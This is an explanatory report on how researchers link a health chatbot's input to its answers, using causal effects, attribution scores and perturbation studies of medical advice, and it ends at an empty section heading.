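# Linking Input to Answer in a Generative Health Chatbot: What Explanation Methods Can and Cannot Show

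## How a health chatbot turns a message into an answer

A health chatbot is a program that answers questions about symptoms, medicines and test results in ordinary language. Older chatbots picked their replies from a stock that people had written in advance. Most current ones are generative. They use a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what text comes next, to compose each answer afresh. Because no person wrote the answer, the reason it came out as it did can't be looked up. Explaining it requires linking parts of the model's input to parts of its output, and both are more complicated than the question and reply on the screen suggest.

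More than 300 million people a week ask the general-purpose chatbot ChatGPT health questions, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). A June survey for Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) found that 34% of US adults use chatbots for at least one health purpose, and a quarter use them to work out what is causing a symptom. Regular use is growing. In May, 29% told the health-policy organisation KFF that they turned to AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in 2024, according to WHIO's *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026). For Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, a panel of Americans shared a year of their ChatGPT conversations, and 10.2% of these were mainly about health and medicine, the largest share of any of the 28 subjects. The panellists volunteered, so they may not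 represent all users.

### A question about a painkiller

Suppose a woman types, "im 58 and on warfarin, my knee really hurts, my sister swears by ibuprofen, should i try it". Warfarin slows the clotting of blood. Ibuprofen can irritate the stomach lining and also interferes with clotting, so people who take both bleed more easily. The chatbot searches a library of patient leaflets and finds one passage in the warfarin leaflet and one in the ibuprofen leaflet, each warning against the combination. It replies, "Avoid ibuprofen while you take warfarin, because together they raise your risk of bleeding," and adds, "Paracetamol is usually a safer choice for knee pain," although neither passage mentions paracetamol.

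A pharmacist might well give the same advice. The advice is sound, but that doesn't show which parts of the input produced it.

### What the model receives

The woman sees only her message and the reply, but the software gives the model a much longer text. This text usually begins with instructions that the company running the chatbot has written and the user never sees, such as to use plain language or to send anyone with chest pain to the emergency services. The earlier conversation comes next. A language model by itself retains nothing from one reply to the next, so the software includes the conversation each time. The input therefore contains the stomach ulcer the woman mentioned twenty minutes ago as well as her current question about her knee.

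Some chatbots also use stored records. In July 2026 OpenAI began letting US users connect Apple Health data and medical records to ChatGPT, which can then draw on medications, lab results and recent visits in any conversation. By default, it asks permission first. ChatGPT can also create "memories" from health conversations and use them in later ones. OpenAI warns that a connected list may still include a drug the patient has stopped taking, so an answer can depend on outdated information that the user did not type.

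In the next step, retrieval, the system searches a collection of documents for text relevant to the question and adds what it finds to the input before the model starts writing. Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu (2025), in *Explainability in the age of large language models for healthcare*, suggest that medical chatbots could use retrieval to support their statements with citations to textbooks, guidelines or studies, but add that poor retrieval can introduce errors. A retrieved passage may also have no effect on the answer. Warnings about warfarin and ibuprofen are common in medical writing, so the model could probably have produced this one from stored knowledge, meaning what it learned in training and can use without a document in the input. The suggestion of paracetamol presumably did come from stored knowledge, since neither leaflet passage contains it.

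Many operators also run safety filters, separate programs that inspect the incoming message, the outgoing answer or both. A filter may block a reply, replace it with a standard one or add a line about seeing a doctor. Text that a filter inserts comes from outside the language model, so studying the model alone cannot explain it.

### One token at a time

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) describes the usual way of making them, byte-pair encoding. The procedure starts from single characters, adds the most frequent adjacent pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats. In its example, "abcababc" becomes "dcddc" once d stands for ab, and then "ede" once e stands for dc. Applied to large amounts of English, the procedure produces a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, in which most common words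 have their own token. Capital and lowercase letters start out as different characters, so "Warfarin" and "warfarin" may reach the model as different tokens. This makes the woman's typing habits part of the input, whether or not they should matter.

The model converts each token into a list of numbers and uses the whole sequence so far to compute, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. *Prεεmpt* (2025), a paper on removing sensitive details from prompts, describes the loop that follows. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and has the model compute new probabilities for the longer text, repeating this until it picks a special token that marks the end. It may always pick the most likely token, or it may draw at random in proportion to the probabilities. With random draws, the same input can give a different output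 on a second run, as Mesinovic and colleagues point out. If a chatbot suggests paracetamol, part of the reason may therefore be chance, and another run might have suggested an ice pack.

In symbols, let x be everything the software has assembled and let y₁, y₂ and so on up to y_T be the tokens of the answer. Then

p(answer | input) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where ∏ₜ means multiplying together one factor for each token, from the first to the last. Each factor is the probability of one token given the input and all the tokens that the model has already written. Take invented numbers, and treat each word as one token. If "Avoid" has a probability of 0.6 as the opening and "ibuprofen" has 0.9 once "Avoid" stands there, the two-word opening has a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Had the draw produced "Many" instead, as the start of "Many people with knee pain", the chance of "ibuprofen" coming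 next would have been close to nil, although the woman's message was the same to the letter.

Each generated token is therefore both output and input, which Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, treats as central to the difficulty of explaining such models. Once the model has produced a token, that token joins the generated prefix, the part of the answer already written, which the model reads when it writes the next token. Nguyen gives the example of translating "The dog is black" into French. When the model comes to write "noir", the words "Le chien est" help to predict it because they call for an adjective, while the English word "black" accounts for its meaning. Anyone who asks what led to "noir" has to specify which of these influences they mean.

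In the answer to the knee question, the words "because together they raise your risk of bleeding" came after "Avoid ibuprofen". They cannot have caused the recommendation, which was already part of the input when the model wrote them and very likely helped to cause them. Some internal trace of bleeding risk may have influenced the model before it wrote "Avoid", but the written reason does not prove this. Many current models write out reasoning before they answer. *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (2025) treats the reasoning and the answer as a single generated sequence, with the reasoning tokens first. Such reasoning is already part of the input when the answer begins, so it can influence the answer, though not necessarily in the way a reader would suppose.

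Most deployed language models write from left to right, predicting the next token. Baptista and colleagues call diffusion models an emerging alternative. These models start from masked or scrambled text and refine all of it over many steps, so the formula above does not describe how they generate text.

### Many inputs, many outputs

An input feature is any part or property of what the model receives that could affect the answer. The woman's message contains several kinds. Her use of warfarin is a clinical concept, a medically meaningful fact that stays the same whether she writes "on warfarin", writes the vaguer "on blood thinners because of my heart valve", or leaves it to her connected records. Her age and painful knee are also clinical concepts. The sister's enthusiasm is a social fact with no pharmacological relevance, though it might still affect the answer of a model that tends to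 agree with its users. The lower case and missing apostrophe are features of style. The software has also added the two leaflet passages and the hidden instructions to the input.

The answer can also be divided into parts: a recommendation (avoid ibuprofen, consider paracetamol), a reason (bleeding) and the wording, which includes its length, plain vocabulary and cautious "usually". Different features of her message could well have influenced different parts. Few people would object if her casual typing had simplified only the wording, but it would be a fault if it had changed the advice.

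Unlike a chatbot, a risk classifier takes a fixed list of features and returns one number. A hospital might use one to estimate a patient's chance of a serious bleed from age, kidney function, current drugs and earlier bleeds. The features are the same for every patient, and the classifier can't take in anything else, such as a sister's opinion. To explain the result, an analyst scores each feature by how much it contributed to that number. This has its own difficulties, but everyone agrees on what the input and output are.

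*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) names two main challenges in extending explanation methods to generative models: the output is text, and the input may be a long text. When the output is text, it is hard to tell whether an answer has changed. "Avoid ibuprofen" and "I'd steer clear of anti-inflammatories like that one" share almost no tokens but give nearly the same advice, whereas inserting the single word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. When the input is long, one can measure the effect of the token "warfarin", the clause around it, the whole message or a leaflet passage, and the results for smaller pieces need not add up to the result for a larger one. A claim that part of the input caused part of the answer has a definite meaning only once someone has chosen both parts.

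### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose the woman asks the chatbot why it warned her against ibuprofen, and it replies that she takes warfarin. That is a sound medical reason, but it may not be what caused the model to give the warning. The model might discourage ibuprofen whenever a user gives an age over 50, or whenever a leaflet passage contains the word "bleeding". In either case, it would have given the same warning if she had never mentioned warfarin.

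Researchers distinguish plausible explanations, which readers find convincing, from faithful ones, which identify what actually produced the answer. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg complained that many authors blur this distinction, and suggested that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. Because it sounds right, such an explanation doesn't prompt people to check it the way an odd-sounding one would.

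Mesinovic and colleagues still blur faithfulness with medical correctness. As an example of a faithfulness metric, they propose testing whether a model's explanation for recommending a certain blood-pressure drug agrees with clinical guidelines. This test is useful for measuring medical correctness, but a model could pass it every time with textbook reasons that had no part in how it chose the drug.

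Language models may well be better at giving plausible explanations than faithful ones. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that self-explanations, the reasons a model writes for its own answer, are plausible by default, and that training on human ratings may work against faithfulness. The argument is persuasive because people who rate an explanation can judge whether it makes sense but can't see the computation behind it. However, it shows only that plausibility is poor evidence of faithfulness. Many plausible explanations may also be faithful, and it is hard to tell which. Because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, researchers rely on indirect tests, each with its own assumptions. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the results of these tests can vary by task and model, and how to validate faithfulness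 remains an open problem.

A faithful explanation may still be of no use to a patient. Moser and Sariyar (2025), in *Explainable Versus Interpretable AI in Healthcare*, distinguish explanation, interpretation and understanding for medical chatbots. In their usage, explanation describes the mechanism or process that led to an outcome, such as the symptoms that contributed to a diagnostic suggestion. Interpretation adapts that explanation to its audience, for instance by approximating a complex model with a simple decision tree. Understanding is the ability a person gains to combine knowledge and apply it. These terms are not settled, and Mesinovic and colleagues use "interpretability" for how well input features account for an output, which is close to what Moser and Sariyar call explanation.

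Linking input to answer is explanation in Moser and Sariyar's sense, and their own examples show how much understanding can differ from it. They hold that a statement need not be strictly factual to help someone understand, and they recommend the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which here means talking about a chatbot as if it had beliefs and wishes. In one of their sample replies, the chatbot tells a diabetic patient to think of fibre as "a speed bump for sugar". The image explains digestion and may help the patient, but it does not explain why the chatbot brought up fibre. Similarly, the woman with the sore knee could come to understand why warfarin and ibuprofen do not mix without learning whether the word "warfarin" in her message had affected the reply.

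## What a causal link between input and answer means

Asking whether the word "warfarin" affected the reply means asking what reply the woman would have received if she had left the word out. Counterfactual theories of causation build on conditionals such as "if the first event had not happened, the second would not have happened either." They became popular after the philosopher David Lewis published his version in 1973. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), the long debate since then has cast doubt on any simple analysis of this kind. The simple idea is still a good starting point for a chatbot, because anyone with access to the chatbot can run it again without the word.

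### The effect of a feature

A single rerun settles little. A different reply on the second run could be chance, so the comparison has to be between probabilities. Suppose that over many runs on her original message, 90% of the replies tell her to avoid ibuprofen, and that this falls to 20% when someone deletes the mention of warfarin and lets the whole system run again. (These and all later probabilities for her case are invented.) The effect of mentioning warfarin on that advice is then 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70, or in symbols

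effect = P(avoid | do(warfarin mentioned)) − P(avoid | do(warfarin deleted))

The do-operator comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The expression do(X = x) means setting X to the value x from outside and letting everything downstream respond as it normally would. This differs from observing that X is x. An analyst reading old conversations may find that people who mention warfarin get more warnings, but those people are also older on average and more likely to mention a heart condition, and either could produce the pattern. Deleting the word from one message does not change the person's age or heart condition. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, calls the resulting difference in outcome the total effect. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, similarly define a concept's effect as the change in a model's distribution of answers when that concept alone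 changes.

The definition leaves open what to put in the word's place. Deleting "on warfarin" gives a patient who mentions no medicines. Writing "on paracetamol" gives her a different medicine, and "not on warfarin" keeps the word but reverses the fact. Each edit tests a different contrast, and the choice can greatly affect the result. In *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026), language models rated the risk of prompts containing several suspicious segments. Replacing the segment type that a model had named as most influential with one from a contrasting category changed the rating about 71% of the time, compared with 31% when the replacement was another segment of the same type.

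### This reply, this message, or patients in general

The 0.70 describes what the chatbot tends to do with her message. She may want to know about the particular reply on her screen, which is a harder question. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that names blue as its favourite colour and adds that blue is the colour of the sea. To find out how it would have continued if it had named purple, one can put "purple" into the text and generate the rest again, but the new random draws may change the continuation for reasons unrelated to the colour. The original draws therefore have to be kept. Even then, the question has no determinate answer without a model of the sampler, because many different sampling mechanisms produce exactly the same probabilities but would select different tokens from the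 same draw after the edit.

Chatzi and colleagues supply such a model. For each possible token, the software adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of the token's probability, then picks the token with the highest total. After an edit, it reuses the same random numbers. If the software picked token A when A had a probability of 0.6 and B had 0.4, it is certain to pick A again after an edit that raises A's probability to 0.7. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) builds on the same construction and stresses that counterfactual questions about one string differ conceptually from questions about interventions.

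Staying close to the original tokens can change what the answer means. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program playing a text adventure that meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. When the bear is replaced with a lion, the token-level method makes "2" more likely, even though option 2 now means facing the animal. Pona and colleagues therefore define the outcome by its meaning, cautious or courageous, and carry that over to the new scene. For medical advice, the outcome to track is likewise whether the reply advises against ibuprofen, however it is worded.

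At the other extreme, a hospital choosing between chatbots would want averages over many patients, but these can mislead an individual. If a relative's recommendation makes the chatbot more lenient with half its users and stricter with the other half, the average effect could be zero even though the recommendation affected everyone.

### Necessary or sufficient

"She was warned because she takes warfarin" could mean that she would not have been warned otherwise, or that taking warfarin is enough to bring about the warning. In *Probabilities of Causation*, Tian and Pearl (2013) define a probability for each meaning. The probability of necessity is the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the feature, given that the feature was present and the outcome occurred. The probability of sufficiency is the probability that adding the feature would have produced the outcome,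 given that both were absent.

Let p₁ be the probability of the advice with warfarin mentioned (0.90) and p₀ the probability without it (0.20). Assume for now that mentioning warfarin never turns a warning into no warning when the random draws stay the same. Tian and Pearl's formulas then give

necessity = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = 0.70 / 0.90 ≈ 0.78

sufficiency = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀) = 0.70 / 0.80 ≈ 0.88

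Without that assumption, the experiment supports only a range of 0.78 to 0.89 for necessity and 0.88 to 1 for sufficiency. More runs would not narrow these ranges, because two separate probabilities don't determine how the same random draw would have turned out under both conditions.

Researchers often use a cruder test of sufficiency, in which they keep one feature, mask the others and check whether the answer stays the same. Pawar and colleagues did this with eight Claude, GPT and Gemini models, on the risk ratings and on a second task, matching invented clients with financial advisers. They ranked the features by this test and by necessity, measured as how often changing a feature changed the output. For the features each model had cited as its main reasons, the correlation between the two rankings ranged across models from 0.38 to 0.87 in the risk task and from 0.18 to 0.35 in the adviser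 task. Each score was based on three runs, so some of the disagreement may be noise. Still, calling one feature "the most important" is ambiguous without specifying the sense of importance.

Sufficiency also depends on which other parts of the input the test leaves unmasked. Pawar and colleagues masked the client's other 17 details but kept the list of advisers, because without it there was nothing to choose from. Similarly, "warfarin" could hardly be sufficient for a warning about ibuprofen if the test also masked the question about ibuprofen.

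### Two routes from the message to the answer

The word "warfarin" can reach the answer in two ways. The model reads it in the message, and the search program uses it to find leaflet passages, which the model also reads. Suppose someone deletes the word but keeps the two passages that the original search found, and the probability of the advice falls from 0.90 to 0.75. The direct effect of the word is then 0.15. Rerunning the search without the word lowers the probability to 0.20, so the other 0.55 of the total effect comes through retrieval. An analyst could therefore correctly report that mentioning warfarin made little difference or a large one, depending on whether the test kept the original passages or reran the search.

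Pearl distinguishes two kinds of direct effect. For a controlled direct effect, the analyst fixes the intermediate step at a chosen value. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) writes this, for an intermediate variable M fixed at m, as

E(Y | do(X = 1, M = m)) − E(Y | do(X = 0, M = m))

where E is the average outcome. For a natural direct effect, the intermediate step stays at whatever value it had before the change. Pearl's illustration is a patient who takes aspirin only when on a certain treatment, which works only in combination with aspirin. Give the treatment while holding aspirin at its earlier level, zero, and nothing happens, so there is no natural direct effect. Fix aspirin at some positive dose and the treatment works, so there is a controlled one.

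For the knee question, suppose that the search without "warfarin" finds two passages about knee pain that don't mention blood thinners. Four combinations are possible:

| Probability of advice to avoid ibuprofen | Original two passages | Passages found without "warfarin" |
|---|---|---|
| Message mentions warfarin | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Mention deleted | 0.75 | 0.20 |

Deleting the word first and then changing the passages takes the value from 0.90 to 0.20 in steps of 0.15 and 0.55. Changing the passages first gives steps of 0.50 for the passages and 0.20 for the word. Pearl proved that, in general, the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. Direct and indirect effects measured from the same starting point add up to the total effect in linear models, but not in general. Here, starting from the bottom right, adding the word alone contributes 0.20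 and changing the passages alone contributes 0.55. Their sum is 0.75, more than the true total of 0.70. Anyone who reports that a certain share of the effect "ran through retrieval" therefore has to specify what was held fixed.

Two routes can also have opposite effects. In another of Pearl's examples, a contraceptive pill may cause blood clots directly but also prevent some by reducing pregnancies, which raise the risk of clots, so a total effect near zero would not show that the pill was harmless.

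In medicine, natural direct effects are hard to measure because researchers would have to observe the same person both with and without treatment. The company running a chatbot can measure them more easily, by saving the passages from the first run and supplying them again with an edited message. The woman can't do this, because the search runs again when she sends an edited message. At best, she learns the total effect.

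### When either passage is enough

If the message still mentions warfarin and both the warfarin and ibuprofen leaflets are present, the probability of the advice is 0.90. Removing either leaflet leaves it at 0.90, because both carry the same warning. It falls to 0.40 only when both are removed. Anyone who tested the passages one at a time would conclude that the documents had no influence, although together they account for a difference of 0.50. This is overdetermination, in which several features are each enough on their own, so removing any one of them changes nothing.

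Halpern and Pearl (2013), in *Causes and Explanations*, give an example with the same structure, in which two arsonists drop matches in a dry forest and either match would be enough to burn it down. Neither arsonist made a difference, given the other, yet it would be absurd to say that neither caused the fire. Halpern and Pearl therefore test whether the outcome depends on an event under a contingency, an altered state of the other variables. If the second arsonist had dropped no match, the fire would have depended on the first, so the first counts as a cause, and by the same reasoning so does the second. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) reaches the same conclusion for a forest fire where lightning and a match would each have been enough.

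*Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) uses a later, stricter version of the definition, which lets the analyst hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. Because the second leaflet was present, removing the first alone does not change the answer under this rule. Only the pair counts as a cause, and each leaflet bears half the responsibility. The two sides disagree about what to call a cause, but both could accept the same figures for every combination of passages. Those figures are therefore better to report, especially because these definitions assume a system whose workings are known and deterministic, whereas a leaflet only changes the probability of an answer.

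Backup causes produce a similar problem. Woydt and colleagues use the standard example of Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock hits first, but Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later. A search program that always returns two passages can create the same situation. If a tester deletes the warfarin leaflet from the library, a hospital handout with the same warning may take its place. The advice then stays the same, even though the handout was not part of the model's input in the original run. The tester can avoid this problem by keeping the handout out of the input when testing the leaflet.

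Testing combinations takes a lot of computation, since twenty features have more than a million possible subsets. Woydt and colleagues present the first procedure guaranteed to find every actual cause, and demonstrate it on systems of up to 15 variables whose equations they already know. Editing the input also cannot remove some of the overdetermination. The 0.40 that remains without either passage presumably comes partly from the model's stored knowledge, which is not part of the message.

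### The Attribution Contract

Instead of running these experiments, many explanation methods compute an attribution score for each input feature, a number for its contribution to a stated output. Nguyen argues that in a generative model, these scores have no fixed meaning until someone states five things, which together make up an Attribution Contract: the model quantity that the scores divide up, what stays fixed, the output to be explained, the process that generates it, and the features eligible to receive a score.

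| Choice | Why did "ibuprofen" follow "Avoid"? | What in her message led to the first sentence? |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Log-probability of "ibuprofen" | Log-probability of the whole sentence |
| Held fixed | Nothing | Instructions, passages and the sentence as written |
| Output | One word | The sentence |
| Process | Left to right, one token at a time | The same, summed over all its tokens |
| Eligible features | Everything before the word, including "Avoid" | Her message only |

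Under the contract for the single word, "Avoid" may well receive a high score, and that score would be correct, because the word makes a drug name likely to come next. But the score doesn't show that her message hardly mattered. Nguyen calls this mistake the self-attribution fallacy, which is treating a score on the model's own earlier words as evidence about the prompt's influence.

To see how large the problem could be, Nguyen had a small open model, OLMoE-1B-7B, answer 120 questions from the Natural Questions collection. Nguyen scored the inputs with Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along a path from a blank input to the real one. The generated prefix received 29% of the total attribution, the user's question 25%, and the system's instructions 10%. The remaining 36% went to formatting markers, much of it to the marker that opens the text.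 When Nguyen held the prefix fixed and scored only the prompt, about half of the five top-ranked prompt tokens changed. The ranking also changed when Nguyen scored the logarithm of a token's probability instead of the probability itself, with a correlation of only 0.47 between the two. These results show that the prefix can receive a large enough share of the attribution to mislead, but the percentages are weak evidence about a health chatbot's longer replies, because the test used one method and factual questions with answers of at most 16 tokens.

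The contract also determines how to check a score. After editing the prompt, we can either rescore the original answer by computing how probable the same words are now, or let the model generate a new answer. Nguyen warns that these checks belong to different contracts, and in the knee example they could easily give different results. The chatbot's reply began "Avoid ibuprofen while you take warfarin". Once the message no longer mentions warfarin, that exact sentence becomes very improbable, even if the chatbot would still discourage ibuprofen in other words because of the user's age. Rescoring would then exaggerate how much removing the mention of warfarin changes the advice.

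Rescoring one word at a time can err in the opposite direction, by hiding a dependence. Suppose deleting warfarin cuts the probability of opening with "Avoid" from 0.6 to 0.1, while the probability of "ibuprofen" after "Avoid" stays at 0.9. The probability of opening with "Avoid ibuprofen" falls from 0.54 to 0.09, but all of the drop occurs at "Avoid", so "ibuprofen" seems not to depend on warfarin at all.

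Generating a new reply each time comes closer to what a patient would ask, but it takes many runs, and a person or program must judge what each reply advises. With 100 runs per condition, a measured drop from 0.90 to 0.75 has a margin of error of about plus or minus 0.10, so the direct effect of 0.15 could be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.25.

### What attribution scores can't guarantee

Even with a clear contract, some widely used scores may not support the conclusions people draw from them. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over a set of baseline inputs. It is linear if, whenever a model is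 a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. SHAP is based on Shapley values, a way of dividing a total among contributors.

Suppose a program predicts bleeding risk from the dose of one drug. The baseline dose is 2 mg, the patient takes 5 mg, and the program returns 30% for both. Completeness requires the dose's score to equal the difference between the two predictions, 0.30 − 0.30 = 0. The prediction might be 30% at every dose, or it might dip between 2 and 5 mg, return to 30% at 5 mg, and reach 45% at 6 mg. The score is zero in both cases, so the patient can't learn from it whether a higher dose would change the prediction.

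The theorem generalises this. It assumes that the feature can vary over an interval around the patient's value, that some baseline inputs lie outside the part of that interval under study, and that the class of models is rich enough to take simple bent shapes elsewhere, as ordinary neural networks can. Then for any two ways the model might behave near the patient's value, there are models that behave in these two ways and receive the same score. A test based on the score alone must satisfy

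specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where sensitivity is the rate at which the test detects a behaviour that is there and specificity the rate at which it correctly reports that the behaviour is absent. A coin flip, with 0.5 for each, does as well.

This is a worst-case result, and the methods might do better on real models. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training networks on five tabular and three image datasets. In almost all the experiments, SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing, both at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output and at detecting whether the output was sensitive to it. Simpler methods that use only the immediate neighbourhood of an input sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images.

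It is less clear how far this applies to text. The proof covers continuous features, and Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to extend to discrete features with more than a few values, but a leaflet passage has only two values, present or absent. The overdetermined passages still show a related gap between scores and the effects of deletion. Shapley values would give each passage 0.25, which correctly adds up to 0.50, but deleting one passage changes the probability by 0 and deleting both changes it by 0.50, so neither experiment yields 0.25. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and finds that scoring features in groups can avoid the problem. For the leaflets, that would mean giving the pair of passages one score.

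The theorem still allows the scores to be exact if the model is linear. For a small enough change to a feature, the gradient, which is the output's local rate of change, reliably shows whether the model is sensitive to that feature. Querying the model repeatedly is also always an option. For ten features and a model whose output can't change faster than its input, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect a relevant sensitivity more than 90% of the time without false alarms. That number is manageable for a small classifier but demanding for a chatbot, where estimating a single probability may already take a hundred replies.

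Some scores can still be useful despite the theorem. In Nguyen's experiment, Integrated Gradients was not complete in practice, so it fell outside the theorem's assumptions. Removing tokens in the order of its scores beat removing them in random order for 91% of the output tokens tested. This result supports using scores to choose which features to edit first, but it does not justify skipping the edits.

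### What an interpretable answer requires

"She was warned because she mentioned warfarin" becomes a claim that others can check when whoever makes it specifies:

- the outcome, defined by meaning, such as "advises against ibuprofen";
- the edit, including what replaced the deleted words;
- what stayed fixed and what ran again, above all the search and the text already written;
- which features the test removed together as well as singly;
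- whether the claim concerns this one reply, repeated runs on her message or an average over patients, and how many runs support it.

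## Experiments that change the patient's message

Editing a patient's message and comparing the chatbot's answers requires no access to the model's internals, so it works even on closed commercial products. Researchers have used this method to measure how medical advice depends on typing errors, gender, income and the opinions of friends and family.

### How a paired-prompt experiment works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the careless typing in the woman's message about warfarin and ibuprofen affects the advice. The researcher makes a counterfactual edit by restoring the capitals and the apostrophe in a copy of the message, without changing the wording. The chatbot then answers each version many times, each time in a new conversation so that no earlier reply carries over. Since the replies are free text, a person or another program must label each one by what it recommends, such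 as self-care, a visit to a doctor or a test. The researcher then compares how often each version leads to each recommendation.

Chance alone will produce some difference. With 50 replies to each version, about half of them recommending a visit, the standard error of the difference between the two rates is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 50) = 0.10

The margin of error is about twice that, so the two rates could easily differ by 0.15 even if the typing had no effect. Narrowing the margin to 0.05 would take about 770 replies to each version. Most studies use many messages and collect only a few replies to each. Averaging across messages reduces the noise, so these studies can estimate the average effect fairly precisely, but not the effect for any single message.

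Some studies count how many answers change after an edit, and this count needs a baseline. If a model recommends a visit with probability p, two runs on the identical message disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 18% when p is 0.9 and 50% when p is 0.5. *Accuracy of a Commercial Large Language Model (ChatGPT) to Perform Disaster Triage* separated variation between prompts from variation between repeated runs by running nine prompts on 391 simulated patients ten times each. Subtracting the baseline can still miss an edit's effect. If p is 0.5 for the original message, the replies to the original and edited messages will disagree half the time whatever the edit does, so an edit that raised p from 0.5 to 0.9 would not increase the expected count. Counting changes toward and away from recommending a visit separately is safer.

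### Typing errors, tone and gender

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, tested whether medically irrelevant changes to patients' messages alter the treatment that models recommend. They used 61 questions attached to cancer case summaries that GPT-4 had written, and 147 health questions from Reddit. They edited each in nine ways. Llama-3-8B, a small open model, swapped the patient's gender, removed it, or rewrote the message in uncertain or "colorful" language. Simple scripts changed full stops to exclamation marks, put the text in all capitals or all lower case, added typos at 3% of character positions, or added extra white space at 1.5%.

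GPT-4, Llama-3-70B, Llama-3-8B and Palmyra-Med, a model built for medicine, each answered every version three times. Llama-3-8B then coded each reply on three yes-or-no questions: whether it told the patient to manage at home, to visit a clinician, or to have a medical resource such as a lab test. The results below, averaged over models and datasets, are in percentage points above what the researchers found when they reran the original message.

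| Edit | Self-care advice changed | Self-care advice changed towards less care | Visit advice changed towards less care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 3.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) | 1.9 |
| White space | 6.4 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
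| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 3.9 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.8 |

The first column counts changes in either direction. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reported these changes as a 7 to 9 percent increase in suggestions to self-manage, which overstates the result. The second column, which is closer to that claim, has smaller figures. Typos made self-care advice less stable without clearly pushing it towards less care.

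The researchers also had clinicians' answers for some of the cases. Judged by those answers, wrongful reductions in care on the self-care question rose by 1.8 to 5.9 points. Overall accuracy did not change, so a test of accuracy alone would have missed the increase.

Another experiment tested seven of the edits on the same models, using about 1,300 diagnostic cases, mostly from medical licensing exams. Accuracy fell by 5 to 9 points. Gourabathina and colleagues conclude that conversation amplifies the problem, but their figures give this little support because the average drop was 7.5 points when the model read a written case and 7.6 when it questioned a simulated patient over several turns.

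The edits also affected men and women differently. On the visit question, most edits changed more answers for women than for men, and more often wrongly steered women away from a clinician. Extra white space led to about 7% more errors for women than for men. On the self-care question, answers for men varied more, but women more often received mistaken advice to stay at home.

These gaps are weaker evidence about gender than the gender swap, which keeps the case the same, because the men and women in the datasets were asking about different problems. The study also compared patients whom a model guessed to be male or female after the researchers had removed the gender markers. This comparison is even weaker evidence about gender. No model guessed correctly more than 60% of the time. Among the cancer questions, none of the patients whom GPT-4 took for women had received urgent advice from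 it, so a gap between the guessed groups could reflect how serious the cases seemed.

All four models are now several generations old, and the size of these effects may be quite different in current chatbots.

Clinicians might also respond to a patient's tone. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compares four models with 36 medical students, whom it calls clinicians, on 800 original and edited texts. Three students read each text. On average, the students recommended self-care about 37 percentage points more often than the models.

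MedPerturb measures stability with mutual information, meaning how well the answer to an original text predicts the answer to its edited version. The students scored higher than the models on nearly every comparison of gender and tone, and the paper concludes that models are more sensitive to such edits. However, mutual information can't be high when the answers vary little from case to case. A model that recommends self-care to the same 2 patients out of 100 both times scores only 0.10, although none of its answers changed. Readers who recommend it to 40 out of 100 each time, but change their answers for 20 of the 100, score 0.18. The models in MedPerturb almost never recommended self-care and almost always recommended tests or referrals, so their low scores may partly reflect this uniformity. On the other hand, no student saw two versions of the same case, so the students' scores include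 disagreement between different people and probably understate how stable each student was. The models may well be more sensitive, but this measure can't show whether they are.

The students did react strongly to another kind of edit, in which GPT-4 turned 100 written cases into doctor-patient conversations and then into summaries. With the summaries, students recommended self-care over 30% more often and tests or referrals about 20% less often, while the models' average recommendations barely changed. This may be because the summaries left out or played down something important.

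### Labels, relatives and earlier answers

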